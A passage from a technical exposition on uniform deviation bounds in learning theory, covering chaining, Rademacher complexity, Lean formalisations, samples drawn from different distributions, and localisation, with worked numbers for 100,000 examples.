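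### The numbers for 100,000 examples

We take d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05. These values suit the clipped affine scores based on nine measurements, with absolute error as the loss, if we cover the scores and transfer the cover to the losses.

For the tail bound, we need the t at which the right-hand side equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

ln(8 · 11e / 0.05) + 10 ln(16e/t) = 100,000 t² / 128,

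or 8.47 + 10 ln(43.5/t) = 781t². At t = 0.275, both sides are about 59.1. The tail bound therefore guarantees a uniform deviation of at most about 0.28.

For the bound that uses McDiarmid's inequality, take a cover of radius ε = 0.002. Then

ln(2K(0.002)) = ln 22 + 1 + 10 ln(1,000e) ≈ 83.2,

and √(2 · 83.2 / 100,000) ≈ 0.041. The bound on E[Δ] is 2(0.002 + 0.041) ≈ 0.086. McDiarmid's inequality adds √(ln 20 / 200,000) ≈ 0.004, for a total of about 0.09.

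Subtracting 1/2 from every loss, as described earlier, halves the finite-maximum term. With a cover of radius 0.0012, the total then falls to about 0.048. For comparison, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 0.004 for a single function chosen in advance.

| Bound (d = 10, 5% failure probability) | Deviation with 100,000 examples | Examples needed for a deviation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Tail bound | 0.28 | 3,900,000 |
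| Expectation and McDiarmid | 0.09 | 341,000 |
| The same, after subtracting 1/2 from the losses | 0.048 | 93,000 |
| One fixed function (Hoeffding) | 0.004 | 738 |

The tail bound is weak because its proof halves the threshold three times, first to introduce the ghost sample, then to discard it, and finally to pass to the cover. Each halving multiplies the required number of examples by four. The random signs also double the range of each term, which multiplies that number by four again. Together these steps reduce the 2nt² in Hoeffding's exponent to nt²/128, a factor of 256.

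Some of this loss is avoidable. If we keep the ghost sample and cover the class on all 2n points, the same argument gives

P(Δ > t) ≤ 4 K(t/8) exp(−nt²/32),

and the guaranteed deviation falls to about 0.144. The bound based on the expectation is still better, because it separates the cost of the class from the cost of high confidence. Reducing the failure probability from 5% to one in a million raises it only from 0.089 to 0.094.

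### How many examples are enough?

To turn the bound into a sample size, fix a target deviation t and divide it among the three terms. Let the cover use a quarter of t, the finite-maximum term half and McDiarmid's term a quarter. This means taking ε = t/8 and requiring

n ≥ (32/t²) ln(2K(t/8)) and n ≥ (8/t²) ln(1/δ).

Since ln K(t/8) is about d ln(16e/t) plus a smaller term, a sample size of order

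(d ln(1/t) + ln(1/δ)) / t²

is enough for small t. For t = 0.05, d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the fixed division asks for about 919,000 examples. Choosing the cover radius numerically reduces this to the 341,000 in the table. Halving the target deviation requires slightly more than four times as many examples, while doubling d roughly doubles the number.

These figures cover the worst class of pseudo-dimension d, and a particular class can need far fewer. Suppose a linear score is the inner product of a weight vector w, of length at most W, with a measurement vector x, of length at most X. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest signed average over all such w is

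(W/n) ‖σ_1x_1 + … + σ_nx_n‖.

The expected squared length of this sum is at most nX², because the signs make the cross terms average to 0. The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most XW/√n for any number of measurements.

With 100,000 examples and XW = 1, this bound is 0.0032, while the single-scale bound for d = 10 is 0.043. This bound stays smaller until XW reaches about 13. By the contraction lemma, it also applies to the absolute errors.

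Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, proved this inequality in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also proved a version in which each of k measurements lies between −X and X and the absolute weights sum to at most W. The complexity is then at most

(XW/√n) √(2 ln(2k)).

For k = 1,000 measurements and XW = 1, this is about 0.012 with 100,000 examples. The single-scale bound for d = 1,000 is about 0.35. Both norm-based inequalities hold for every fixed list of examples, so they apply no matter how the distributions differ.

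*Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* benefits from the same effect, so its uniform bound on the gradient of ridge regression doesn't depend on the number of features d. The sample size in its replicability theorem still grows like d³ because the algorithm rounds every weight to a grid, and two runs must agree in all d coordinates after rounding.

### Chaining

The sample size above contains the factor ln(1/t) because the proof uses a single fine cover and ignores how similar the signed averages of neighbouring functions are.

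Chaining approximates each function in stages, starting with a coarse cover and correcting the approximation with finer ones. As the covers get finer, the possible corrections become more numerous but smaller, so even the largest late correction has little effect. *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) describes chaining as a generic way to estimate the empirical Rademacher complexity from covering numbers.

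To carry this out, fix the sample and measure distances with d_2. Let c be an upper bound on the distance of every function in F from the zero function, so that c = 1 always works for losses between 0 and 1. Define the radii

ε_j = c / 2^j, for j = 0, 1, 2, …

At radius ε_0 = c, the zero function alone covers the class. For each j ≥ 1, take a smallest ε_j-cover consisting of functions in F, and let π_j(f) be the covering function nearest to f. With π_0(f) = 0, every function has the decomposition

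f = [π_1(f) − π_0(f)] + … + [π_J(f) − π_{J−1}(f)] + [f − π_J(f)].

The signed average of f is the sum of the signed averages of these pieces. The last piece contributes at most ε_J, because every sign has absolute value 1 and d_1 ≤ d_2.

Each of the other brackets is a link. By the triangle inequality, the j-th link has length at most

ε_j + ε_{j−1} = 3ε_j.

A pair of covering functions determines the link, so there are at most N(ε_j) N(ε_{j−1}) ≤ N(ε_j)² different links at stage j. The finite-maximum lemma also holds in a version for short vectors. If N vectors have root-mean-square length at most r, their largest signed average has expected value at most r√(2 ln N / n). The proof is the same, except that the sum of v_i² is now at most nr² instead of n. With r = 3ε_j and N(ε_j)² vectors, the expected maximum over the j-th links is at most

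3ε_j √(4 ln N(ε_j) / n) = 6ε_j √(ln N(ε_j) / n).

It remains to add up the stages. Since ε_j = 2(ε_j − ε_{j+1}), we can write the j-th term as

12(ε_j − ε_{j+1}) √(ln N(ε_j) / n).

Covering numbers grow as the radius shrinks, so this is at most 12/√n times the integral of √(ln N(u)) from ε_{j+1} to ε_j. The integrals for successive stages join up. If we stop at the largest J for which ε_{J+1} is still at least ε, then the last piece is less than 4ε. For 0 < ε < c/2, the complexity without absolute values is therefore at most

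4ε + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(u)) du, with u running from ε to c/2.

This is Dudley's entropy integral, in the form that Sonoda and colleagues checked in Lean. "Entropy" here means the logarithm of the covering number.

### How the logarithm disappears

For pseudo-dimension d, the covering number in d_2 is at most K(u²). Since 1 + ln(d + 1) ≤ d ln(2e) for every whole number d ≥ 1,

ln N(u) ≤ d ln(2e) + d ln(2e/u²) = 2d ln(2e/u).

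This tends to infinity as u approaches 0, but its square root grows slowly enough that its integral from 0 to 1/2 is finite, at most about 1.29√d. Letting ε tend to 0 in Dudley's bound gives a complexity of at most 15.5√(d/n).

One-sided symmetrisation doubles this to 31√(d/n) in each direction. Applying McDiarmid's inequality to each direction with failure probability δ/2 gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

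Δ ≤ 31√(d/n) + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

A sample size of order (d + ln(1/δ))/t² is therefore enough, without the factor ln(1/t).

The logarithm disappears because the links shrink faster than √(ln N(ε_j)) grows. At stage j, the length of a link is proportional to 2^(−j), while √(ln N(ε_j)) grows only like √(dj), and the products √j / 2^j have a finite sum. A single fine cover leaves the logarithm in the bound because it combines the full length of the vectors with the large number of functions at the finest scale.

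### A lower bound of the same order

No theorem that holds for every class of pseudo-dimension d can improve on the order √(d/n). To see this, take any class of yes-or-no functions with VC dimension d, with d even for simplicity. Choose d points that the class shatters and divide them into d/2 pairs. Assign m = 2n/d examples to each pair, and draw every example independently, with each equally likely to be either point of its pair. Examples assigned to different pairs then have different distributions.

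Since the class shatters the points, some function equals 1 at whichever point of each pair occurred more often and 0 at the other point. This function has average risk 1/2. In each pair, it collects |S|/2 more ones than expected, where S is a sum of m random signs. Hence

E[Δ] ≥ (1/n) · (d/2) · E|S|/2.

The expected value of S² is m, and that of S⁴ is at most 3m². Hölder's inequality then gives E|S| ≥ √(m/3), and substituting m = 2n/d yields

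E[Δ] ≥ 0.2 √(d/n).

For d = 10 and n = 100,000, this lower bound guarantees an expected deviation of at least 0.002, and a normal approximation puts the actual value near 0.0028. The best upper bound in the table, 0.048, is about seventeen times that approximation. The upper and lower bounds have the same rate but very different constants.

The lower bound does not hold for every real-valued class of pseudo-dimension d, because multiplying all the functions in a class by 0.001 leaves its pseudo-dimension unchanged but makes every deviation a thousand times smaller.

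### Why the better rate gives a worse number

For d = 10, Haussler's theorem gives ln N(u) ≤ 20.3 + 20 ln(1/u) in the distance d_2. Textbooks often let the entropy integral run up to 1. Its value is then about 6.19, and with 100,000 examples the bound on the Rademacher complexity is

12 · 6.19 / √100,000 ≈ 0.24.

The derivation above allows us to stop integrating at 1/2, which reduces the integral to about 3.63 and the bound to 0.14. A single cover of radius 0.002 gives a bound of 0.043.

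The trouble starts at the coarsest scale. The first term of the chaining sum, for ε_1 = 1/2, is

6 · ½ · √(34.2 / 100,000) ≈ 0.055,

which already exceeds the whole single-scale bound. Finer stages add 0.033, 0.019, 0.010 and so on. Chaining saves a factor of order √(ln n), but a factor of 12 outweighs that at any realistic sample size. With these constants, the entropy integral gives the smaller number only when n is above about 10^78.

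The chain can also be built backwards from the finest cover, choosing π_{j−1}(f) as the covering function nearest to π_j(f) rather than to f. Each link then has length at most ε_{j−1} = 2ε_j, and its finer end determines it, so stage j has only N(ε_j) links. With these changes, the same calculation gives the constant 4√2 ≈ 5.7 instead of 12. The bound falls from 0.14 to 0.065, and the sample size at which chaining overtakes a single cover falls to about 10^15.

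*Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) uses this backward construction, but its theorem has the larger constant 12√2. Its covering numbers allow points outside the set, while the chain needs points inside it, so the proof uses covers of half the radius to convert between the two. The integral in the theorem also runs up to the full diameter of the set. For the class considered here, the theorem gives about 0.33.

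Chained bounds for rare events have similar difficulties. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) takes one from a textbook by Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart. It assumes independence but not identical distributions. If every event in a class of VC dimension d has probability at most p for each example, the expected largest excess of an event's frequency over its probability is at most

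72 √(pd ln(4e²/p) / n),

provided that p ≥ 120d ln(4e²/p)/n. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the smallest p that satisfies the condition is about 0.072, and the bound there is about 0.47. The single-scale bound of 0.086 on E[Δ] is much smaller, even though it takes no account of the events being rare.

Chaining is therefore mainly useful for finding the correct rate. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* uses it to refine the logarithmic factor in a uniform Bernstein inequality. Someone who wants a numerical guarantee for a particular sample should calculate both the chaining bound and the single-scale bound and use the smaller.

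### Suprema over uncountable classes

P(Δ > t) is defined only if the samples with Δ > t form a measurable set, meaning one that can be assigned a probability. They always do for a countable class of measurable functions. The supremum Δ exceeds t exactly when at least one function has a deviation above t, so the set is a countable union of measurable sets, which is measurable. If the class is uncountable, the union may not be measurable.

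Without some condition of this kind, the theorem can be false. If we assume the continuum hypothesis, an axiom about the sizes of infinite sets that is consistent with the usual axioms of mathematics, we can order the numbers between 0 and 1 so that only countably many come before any given number. For each x, let f_x equal 1 at x and at everything before x in this order, and 0 elsewhere.

The sets on which these functions equal 1 are nested, so the class has VC dimension 1. If the examples are uniformly distributed, every f_x has average risk 0, because it equals 1 only on a countable set, which has probability 0. But any finite sample has a last member x in the new order, and f_x equals 1 at every example. The uniform deviation is therefore 1 for every sample, however large.

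The proof fails when it averages over a real example and its ghost together. The real example comes before the ghost with probability 0 if we hold the ghost fixed, but with probability 1 if we hold the real example fixed. The set of pairs in which the real example comes first is not measurable, so the two orders of averaging give different answers and the exchange step is invalid.

A common way to exclude such classes is to require pointwise measurability. Giessing (2018), in *Four Lectures on Empirical Process Theory*, calls F pointwise measurable if it contains a countable subset G such that every f in F is the pointwise limit of a sequence of functions in G. Along such a sequence, the empirical risks converge to R̂(f), and the average risks converge to P̄f by the dominated convergence theorem, because the losses are bounded. The supremum over F therefore equals the supremum over the countable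 set G, which is measurable. The argument applies to each P_i separately, so it also works for unequal distributions.

Creatinine thresholds meet the condition when G is the set of rational thresholds, because any θ is a limit of rational numbers above it. The reordered class does not meet it, because the functions in any countable set from the class equal 1 at only countably many numbers in total, so every limit of these functions is 0 at all the other numbers.

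### What the Lean proofs assume

Anyone using a proof assistant must deal with measurability explicitly. Sonoda and colleagues first proved their uniform bound for countable classes. They then extended it to functions f_θ whose parameter θ ranges over a separable space, meaning one with a countable dense subset, provided that f_θ(z) is continuous in θ for every fixed z. The extension works because a continuous function has the same supremum over a dense subset as over the whole space.

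The average risk must also be continuous in θ. Their proof of this requires the parameter space to be first countable, so that continuity can be checked using sequences alone. They remark that standard textbooks do not emphasise this condition.

The extended theorem can cover thresholds, even though the loss jumps as θ passes a patient's creatinine level, because it does not require the usual notion of nearness on the real line. If the basic neighbourhoods are half-open intervals that contain their left endpoint, the space is still separable and first countable, and the threshold functions vary continuously with θ.

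Zhang and colleagues handle the uncountable supremum in Dudley's theorem by first bounding the expected maximum over a finite cover, then passing to a countable dense sequence, and finally using continuity to reach the whole set. The second step uses Fatou's lemma, which requires non-negative functions. A maximum of signed sums can be negative, so they subtract a random lower bound before taking the limit and add its expected value back afterwards.

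Signed averages on a fixed sample automatically satisfy the continuity assumption, because two functions that are close in d_2 have similar signed averages for every choice of signs.

Their theorems also state integrability conditions that textbooks tend to omit. Lean sets the integral of a non-integrable function to 0, so an inequality about such an integral could pass the checker without having its intended meaning. For losses between 0 and 1, integrability follows from measurability.

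Neither project states the complete theorem for examples with different distributions. Sonoda and colleagues model the sample as n independent draws from one distribution μ, and their uniform deviation compares the empirical mean with the expected value under μ. Their formal statement needs the i.i.d. assumption, which they call "essential" for symmetrisation, but the argument does not, since the exchange step still works if each pair has its own μ_i.

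The rest of their proof already works for unequal distributions. Their version of McDiarmid's inequality requires the variables to be independent but lets them have different distributions. Their finite-maximum lemma and entropy integral concern a fixed sample, so they don't involve the distributions of the examples. Extending the proof would require redefining the sample and the average risk, and proving symmetrisation again with a separate distribution for each example.

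Part of that work exists in the other project. Zhang and colleagues formalised the Efron–Stein inequality, which bounds the variance of a function of independent variables, allowing each variable its own distribution μ_i. To do so, they proved that replacing one coordinate with a fresh independent draw from the same μ_i leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The exchange step uses a closely related fact about swapping a coordinate with its ghost.

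Their version of Dudley's theorem is more general still, since it applies to any process whose increments have sufficiently light tails, whether or not the process comes from examples. They assume identical distributions only in their application to regression, where the inputs are fixed and the noise variables are independent Gaussians with a common variance. The proof relies on the noise being Gaussian because it uses a concentration inequality for Lipschitz functions of standard Gaussian variables. Equal variances seem less important. If the variances differ but have a common upper bound, the relevant function is still Lipschitz after each variable is rescaled, with a constant that depends on the largest variance.

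## Are examples from different distributions harder to learn from than identical ones?

The complete theorem gives the same bound for every choice of P_1,…,P_n, so we cannot use it to determine whether unequal distributions make the deviation itself larger or smaller. We can find out by comparing two samples with the same average distribution. The separate sample contains one draw from each P_i, and the pooled sample contains n i.i.d. draws from P̄. In the hospital case, the separate sample always has 5,000 records from hospital A. The pooled sample picks a hospital at random for each record, so the number from A varies, with a standard deviation of 50.

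### One function

For a fixed f, both samples have an empirical risk with mean P̄f. Write Var_i(f) for the variance of f(Z_i). The variance of f under P̄ splits into two parts:

Var_P̄(f) = (1/n) Σ Var_i(f) + (1/n) Σ (P_i f − P̄f)².

To prove this, we write P_i f² = Var_i(f) + (P_i f)², average over i and subtract (P̄f)². The average of (P_i f)² exceeds (P̄f)² by the average of (P_i f − P̄f)², which is the second term.

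Dividing the left-hand side by n gives the variance of the pooled sample's empirical risk. Dividing the first term on the right by n gives the variance for the separate sample. The separate sample therefore never has the larger variance, and the two variances are equal only if f has the same expected value under every P_i.

The gain from sampling each source separately is often small. For the rule that errs on 10%, 20% and 30% of patients at the three hospitals, the average variance within a source is 0.135, and pooling adds the variance between the source means, which is 0.0061. With 10,000 records, the standard deviation of the training error is 0.00367 for the separate sample and 0.00376 for the pooled one.

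Exponential moments compare in the same way. For any real s, independence and the arithmetic–geometric mean inequality give

E exp(s Σ f(Z_i)) = Π P_i e^(sf) ≤ ((1/n) Σ P_i e^(sf))^n = (P̄e^(sf))^n,

and the right-hand side is the exponential moment of the pooled sum. So any tail bound that comes from applying Markov's inequality to an exponential, as Hoeffding's and Bernstein's do, also holds for the separate sample with the constants for P̄. *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* uses the same step, in the form of the concavity of the logarithm, to extend bounds for a robust estimator of the mean. The variance in those bounds measures squared distance from the overall mean. It therefore includes the spread between sources and gives up the gain from sampling them separately.

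For yes-or-no losses, we can compare the probabilities themselves. *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (Hoeffding, 1956) shows that, for a fixed expected number of successes, the count varies most when all trials have the same success probability. Equal probabilities give the largest expected value of any strictly convex function of the count. They also give the smallest chance that the count falls between two integers on either side of its mean, unless the range includes every possible count. The rule above makes 1,700 mistakes on average. By a normal approximation, it makes between 1,625 and 1,775 with probability 96.0% on the separate sample and 95.6% on the pooled one.

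### From one function to an average over many

Kiderlen and Pausinger (2020), in *Discrepancy of stratified samples from partitions of the unit cube*, apply this theorem to a whole class. They cut the unit cube into N cells of equal volume and draw one uniform point from each, so the average distribution is uniform on the cube. For every box with one corner at the origin, they compare the share of points in the box with the box's volume, then average the p-th power of the gap over all boxes. For every p > 1, the expected average is strictly smaller than for N i.i.d. uniform points.

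When p = 2, cutting the unit square into vertical strips reduces the expected value to about three fifths of its i.i.d. value for large N. In the paper's numerical experiments, slices perpendicular to the diagonal roughly halve it.

The proof compares the two samples one box at a time. This is enough for an average, because its expected value is the average of the expected values, but a maximum doesn't have this property, so the theorem covers only averages. Kiderlen and Pausinger expect stratification to reduce the largest gap too when the dimension is small, and their computations in dimensions 2, 3 and 5 support this. In high dimensions, the benefit appears only with a large number of points. For a grid of cubic cells, they cite an estimate of around d^d points in dimension d, which is ten billion when d = 10.

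### The largest deviation can be greater

For some classes, separate draws have the larger expected uniform deviation. Let the i-th example be uniform on the interval from i to i + 1, and let F contain every function that equals 1 at exactly one point in each of the n intervals and 0 everywhere else. Every function in F has average risk 0. In the separate sample, each interval contains one example, so some function in F equals 1 at all of them and Δ = 1.

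In the pooled sample, some intervals contain several draws and others none. A function can pick up only one draw per interval, so the uniform deviation is the share of intervals that contain at least one. Its expected value is

q = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n,

which is 0.75 for n = 2 and approaches 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63 as n grows. Spreading the examples evenly over the sources helps this class to memorise them.

The following derivation shows that the ratio cannot become much larger for any class. For each source i, let Z_{i,1}, Z_{i,2}, … be independent draws from P_i, arranged as the i-th row of a table. Each of n pooled draws gets a label chosen uniformly from the n sources, independently of the table. Let N_i be the number of draws labelled i. The first N_i entries of each row i together form a pooled sample, and the first column is a separate sample.

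*On alternative approximating distributions in the multivariate version of Kolmogorov's second uniform limit theorem* (2020) uses a similar construction, replacing each independent observation with a random number of copies from the same source. In that paper, the numbers of copies are independent and Poisson with mean 1. Here they must add up to n, but each is still close to Poisson when n is large, which is why e appears in the result.

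Let Δ_pool be the uniform deviation of the pooled sample. Since nP̄f = Σ P_i f, the pooled sample's deviation for f is W(f) + C(f), where

W(f) = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_{k ≤ N_i} (f(Z_{i,k}) − P_i f),

C(f) = (1/n) Σ_i (N_i − 1) P_i f.

The first term is the noise within the sources and the second is the noise in the counts.

Averaging over the table with the counts held fixed turns W(f) into 0 and leaves C(f) unchanged, so Jensen's inequality gives E sup|C| ≤ E sup|W + C| = E[Δ_pool]. The triangle inequality then gives E sup|W| ≤ 2E[Δ_pool].

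Next, hold the first column of the table fixed and average W(f) over the counts and all later columns. The later draws average to 0, and the first draw in row i contributes only if some label equals i, which has probability q. What remains is q times the deviation of the separate sample. Jensen's inequality now gives qE[Δ] ≤ E sup|W|. Since q is always at least 1 − 1/e,

E[Δ] ≤ (2/q) E[Δ_pool] ≤ 2/(1 − 1/e) · E[Δ_pool] ≈ 3.2 E[Δ_pool].

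We can in fact avoid the factor 2. The count noise C(f) has mean 0 and does not involve the table, so averaging W(f) + C(f) with the first column fixed also leaves q times the deviation of the separate sample. Applying Jensen's inequality once to the sum gives

E[Δ] ≤ E[Δ_pool] / q ≤ 1.59 E[Δ_pool].

The class on the intervals gives equality in the first inequality for every n, so no smaller factor works for all classes. Any bound on the expected uniform deviation of i.i.d. draws from P̄ carries over to separate draws with an increase of at most 59%. This includes bounds that use special features of P̄, which the worst-case packing numbers don't reflect.

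No inequality holds in the other direction. In the earlier case where the i-th example is always the number i and F contains every yes-or-no function, the separate sample has Δ = 0. The pooled sample consists of n draws with replacement from the numbers 1 to n. It misses about 1/e of them, and the function that equals 1 exactly on the missed numbers has empirical risk 0 but true risk about 1/e. The expected uniform deviation of the pooled sample is therefore about 0.37, however large n is.

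### Testing is harder than learning

About k/ε² separate draws are enough to learn P̄ to within ε when there are k possible values. *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* shows that learning from i.i.d. draws takes as many, up to a constant factor.

Checking a hypothesis about P̄ is different. Suppose we want to know whether P̄ is uniform on k values or at least a fixed distance from uniform. With i.i.d. data, about √k examples are enough, because values repeat more often when the distribution is not uniform.

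This evidence can be absent when each source gives only one draw. Suppose we choose n values independently and uniformly, and source i always gives the i-th value. The sample has the same distribution as n draws from uniform sources. But P̄ has support on at most n values, so if n is at most k/2, its total variation distance from the uniform distribution is at least one half. With one draw per source, we therefore need the number of sources to be at least of order k to tell whether P̄ is uniform or far from uniform.

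Drawing twice from each source makes the trick detectable, because the second draw always matches the first. According to *Non-iid hypothesis testing* (2025), two draws per source are enough to test whether P̄ equals any given distribution, provided the number of sources is well above √k/ε² + 1/ε⁴. For ε at or above k^(−1/4), this number matches the i.i.d. requirement up to a constant.

### When the losses are small

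The bounds so far for infinite classes shrink no faster than 1/√n. For a finite class, a rule that makes no mistakes on the sample has a guarantee of order 1/n. Infinite classes have a similar guarantee, because a loss f between 0 and 1 satisfies f² ≤ f, so its variance is no larger than its mean. Functions with low risk therefore fluctuate less, and we can divide each deviation by √(P̄f) before taking the supremum.

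Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a bound of this kind in 1974 for yes-or-no losses and i.i.d. data. The following version of the argument allows different distributions. Suppose some f satisfies

P̄f − R̂(f) > ε√(P̄f).

Its ghost mean has variance at most P̄f/n. By Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, R̂'(f) is at least P̄f − √(P̄f/n) with probability at least one half. In that case,

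R̂'(f) − R̂(f) > u √((R̂(f) + R̂'(f))/2), where u = ε − 1/√n.

This holds because (x − a)/√(x + a) increases with x. The least favourable ghost mean is therefore the smallest one allowed, and at that value both means are at most P̄f.

Now exchange pairs and insert random signs, which leaves R̂(f) + R̂'(f) unchanged. The i-th signed difference has a range of length 2|f(Z_i) − f(Z_i')|, and

Σ (f(Z_i) − f(Z_i'))² ≤ Σ (f(Z_i) + f(Z_i')) = n(R̂(f) + R̂'(f)).

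The sum R̂(f) + R̂'(f) cancels in Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability for each pattern of losses by exp(−nu²/4). By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d has at most Π = (2en/d)^d patterns on the 2n points. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F therefore satisfies

P̄f ≤ R̂(f) + ε√(P̄f), where ε = 1/√n + 2√(ln(2Π/δ)/n).

If R̂(f) = 0, then P̄f ≤ ε², which is of order (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n. For a larger training error, solving the inequality for P̄f gives a gap of roughly ε√R̂(f). The table uses d = 10 and δ = 0.05.

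| Training error | Largest excess of average risk, 100,000 examples | Largest excess of average risk, 400,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0049 | 0.0014 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0045 |
| 20% | 0.034 | 0.017 |

Quadrupling the number of examples reduces the gap by a factor of about 3.6 when the training error is 0, but only halves it when the training error is 20%. With 100,000 examples, all three values in the table are below the general theorem's 0.048.

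Bartlett and Lugosi (1998), in *An inequality for uniform deviations of sample averages from their means*, extended the 1974 result to losses with any value between 0 and 1. Such a class may have infinitely many patterns, so they cover it on the 2n points, measuring the distance between two functions by their largest gap at any point. They subtract a small allowance γ from the deviation to account for the approximation error. They assume i.i.d. data, but only the ghost and exchange steps involve the distributions, and both still work when the distributions differ.

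Their ghost step bounds every variance by 1/4 and so requires n ≥ 1/γ². As a result, neither γ nor the guarantee at zero training error can fall below 1/√n. Bounding the variance by P̄f instead, as above, removes this requirement.

Bartlett and Lugosi also give a sample size for empirical risk minimisation. Let L* be the lowest risk in the class. For the chosen function to have risk within ε of L*, n must be at least the larger of

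(16L*/ε²) · K and (16/ε) · K,

where K is the logarithm of a covering number plus ln(4/δ). For ε = 0.01, this means 1,600K examples if L* = 0 and 32,000K if L* = 0.2. When L* is close to 0, n can be smaller than 1/γ², so the proof needs the modified ghost step, which changes only the constants.

### Talagrand-type inequalities

Michel Talagrand proved an inequality for suprema that, unlike McDiarmid's, accounts for the variance of the losses. His version for i.i.d. variables did not specify the constants.

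Massart (2000), in *About the constants in Talagrand's concentration inequalities for empirical processes*, gave explicit constants for independent variables that may have different distributions. He used Michel Ledoux's entropy method, which bounds the exponential moments of the supremum one coordinate at a time. The distributions can differ because the central inequality holds for any product of probability spaces.

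Klein and Rio (2005), in *Concentration around the mean for maxima of empirical processes*, improved the constants. Like Pollard, they allow a different function for each example. Define the largest within-source variance as

σ² = sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ Var_i(f).

For losses between 0 and 1, their upper-tail inequality implies that with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ ≤ E[Δ] + √(2(σ² + 2E[Δ]) ln(1/δ) / n) + 3 ln(1/δ)/n.

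Suppose n = 100,000, σ² = 0.01, E[Δ] = 0.002 and δ = 0.05. The terms after E[Δ] add 0.0010, while McDiarmid's inequality adds 0.0039. Massart's constants give about 0.0035, so at this sample size most of the benefit comes from the later improvement.

The variance σ² leaves out the spread of the source means. For a yes-or-no loss, P̄f(1 − P̄f) is at least the average of P_i f(1 − P_i f), because the function u(1 − u) is concave, and the difference is the variance of the means P_i f across sources. Klein and Rio point out that this concavity made the variance factor in an earlier inequality of Rio's too large for unequal distributions.

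The known bounds are slightly weaker when the distributions differ. For i.i.d. data, a result of Olivier Bousquet reduces the coefficient in the last term from 3 to 2/3. Panchenko (2003) gives another proof of Talagrand's inequality in *Symmetrization approach to concentration inequalities for empirical processes*. He compares the supremum with an independent copy of itself and then needs only Talagrand's result for sequences of zeros and ones.

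All these inequalities bound how far Δ deviates from E[Δ]. Over the whole class, E[Δ] is usually of order √(d/n), so a better tail inequality alone does not produce a faster rate.

### Localisation

A successful learning algorithm chooses a function near the best one in the class, so we only need to control the deviations of functions near the best one. Arguments that do this are called localisation arguments.

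The deviations in such a neighbourhood are smaller. Major (2022), in *Sharp tail distribution estimates for the supremum of a class of sums*, studied i.i.d. examples and classes of bounded, centred functions whose covering numbers grow polynomially as the radius shrinks. If the class is of fixed complexity and every function has variance at most σ², the largest deviation of an average is of order

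σ √(ln(2/σ) / n),

provided that σ² is at least about (ln n)/n. Indicators of short intervals, minus their means, show that this order is the best possible. Below that variance, the number of examples in a short interval behaves like a Poisson count, and the largest deviation no longer shrinks in proportion to σ.

The expected value under separate draws is at most 59% larger than under pooled sampling. With this comparison, the relevant variance is the one under P̄, which includes the spread between sources.

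Let f* have the lowest average risk in F and let f̂ minimise the empirical risk. Write e = P̄f̂ − P̄f* for the excess risk. Since R̂(f̂) ≤ R̂(f*), e is at most the deviation of the difference f̂ − f*. To bound that deviation by something that shrinks with e, we assume the Bernstein condition: for some constant B and every f in F,

P̄(f − f*)² ≤ B (P̄f − P̄f*).

Functions with nearly the lowest risk must then have nearly the same losses as f*. The difference f̂ − f* has variance at most Be, so apart from constants and a logarithm,

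e ≤ √(dBe/n), and hence e ≤ dB/n.

Because e is random, a full proof divides the class into layers by excess risk and applies a Talagrand-type inequality to each layer. If the condition holds only with (P̄f − P̄f*)^β on the right, for some β between 0 and 1, the same calculation gives the rate n^(−1/(2−β)), which is 1/√n at β = 0 and 1/n at β = 1.

The condition holds with B = 1 if f* makes no errors, because f² ≤ f. With mixed sources, this requires a single function that makes no errors at any source, so having a separate perfect rule for each source is not enough.

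Suppose two hospitals code the outcome in opposite ways for a share p of their patients. Rule g fits the first hospital's coding exactly, and rule h fits the second's, so the condition holds with B = 1 at either hospital alone. But if the first hospital supplies a share (1 + η)/2 of the records for some small η > 0, g's average risk is only ηp lower than h's, while the mean squared difference between their losses is p. The condition then holds only if B ≥ 1/η. Choosing the better rule reliably takes on the order of (1 − p)/(pη²) records, even though the labels at each hospital contain no noise.

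The factor 1 − p comes from separate sampling. If the hospitals disagree about every patient, p = 1 and the within-source variance is 0. Then g always ranks above h in a sample with fixed shares, but the order can be wrong in a pooled sample because the number of records from A varies. The Bernstein condition still requires B ≥ 1/η here, so it can be stricter than necessary for separate sampling.

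For squared error, contradictory sources need not break the condition. Let H be a convex class of scores between 0 and 1, such as all weighted averages of nine existing risk scores, and let h* be the best score in H under P̄. Because H is convex, moving from h* towards another score h cannot reduce the average risk, which implies

P̄f − P̄f* ≥ P̄(h − h*)²,

where f and f* are the squared errors of h and h*. Squared error has Lipschitz constant 2 here, so P̄(f − f*)² is at most 4P̄(h − h*)², and the condition holds with B = 4 for any mixture of sources. Conflicting codes raise the risk of the best weighted average, but the excess risk over it still shrinks like 1/n, up to a logarithm.

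## What does the bound say about predictions on new data?

The complete theorem bounds P̄f, the expected loss under the mixture of distributions that produced the sample. But people use a predictor on another distribution Q, such as next year's patients or the patients of a hospital that supplied no records. To bound the risk Qf, we also need to know how much Qf can differ from P̄f for functions f in F.

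### Adding the discrepancy

The discrepancy between P̄ and Q is the largest difference between their expected losses,

disc(P̄, Q) = sup over f in F of |Qf − P̄f|.

For every f in F,

Qf = R̂(f) + [P̄f − R̂(f)] + [Qf − P̄f] ≤ R̂(f) + Δ + disc(P̄, Q).

The first bracket is at most the uniform deviation Δ and the second is at most the discrepancy, which completes the proof. For empirical risk minimisation, let f_Q be the function in F with the smallest risk under Q. Applying the inequality to f̂, and its mirror image to f_Q, gives

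Qf̂ ≤ Qf_Q + 2Δ + 2 disc(P̄, Q).

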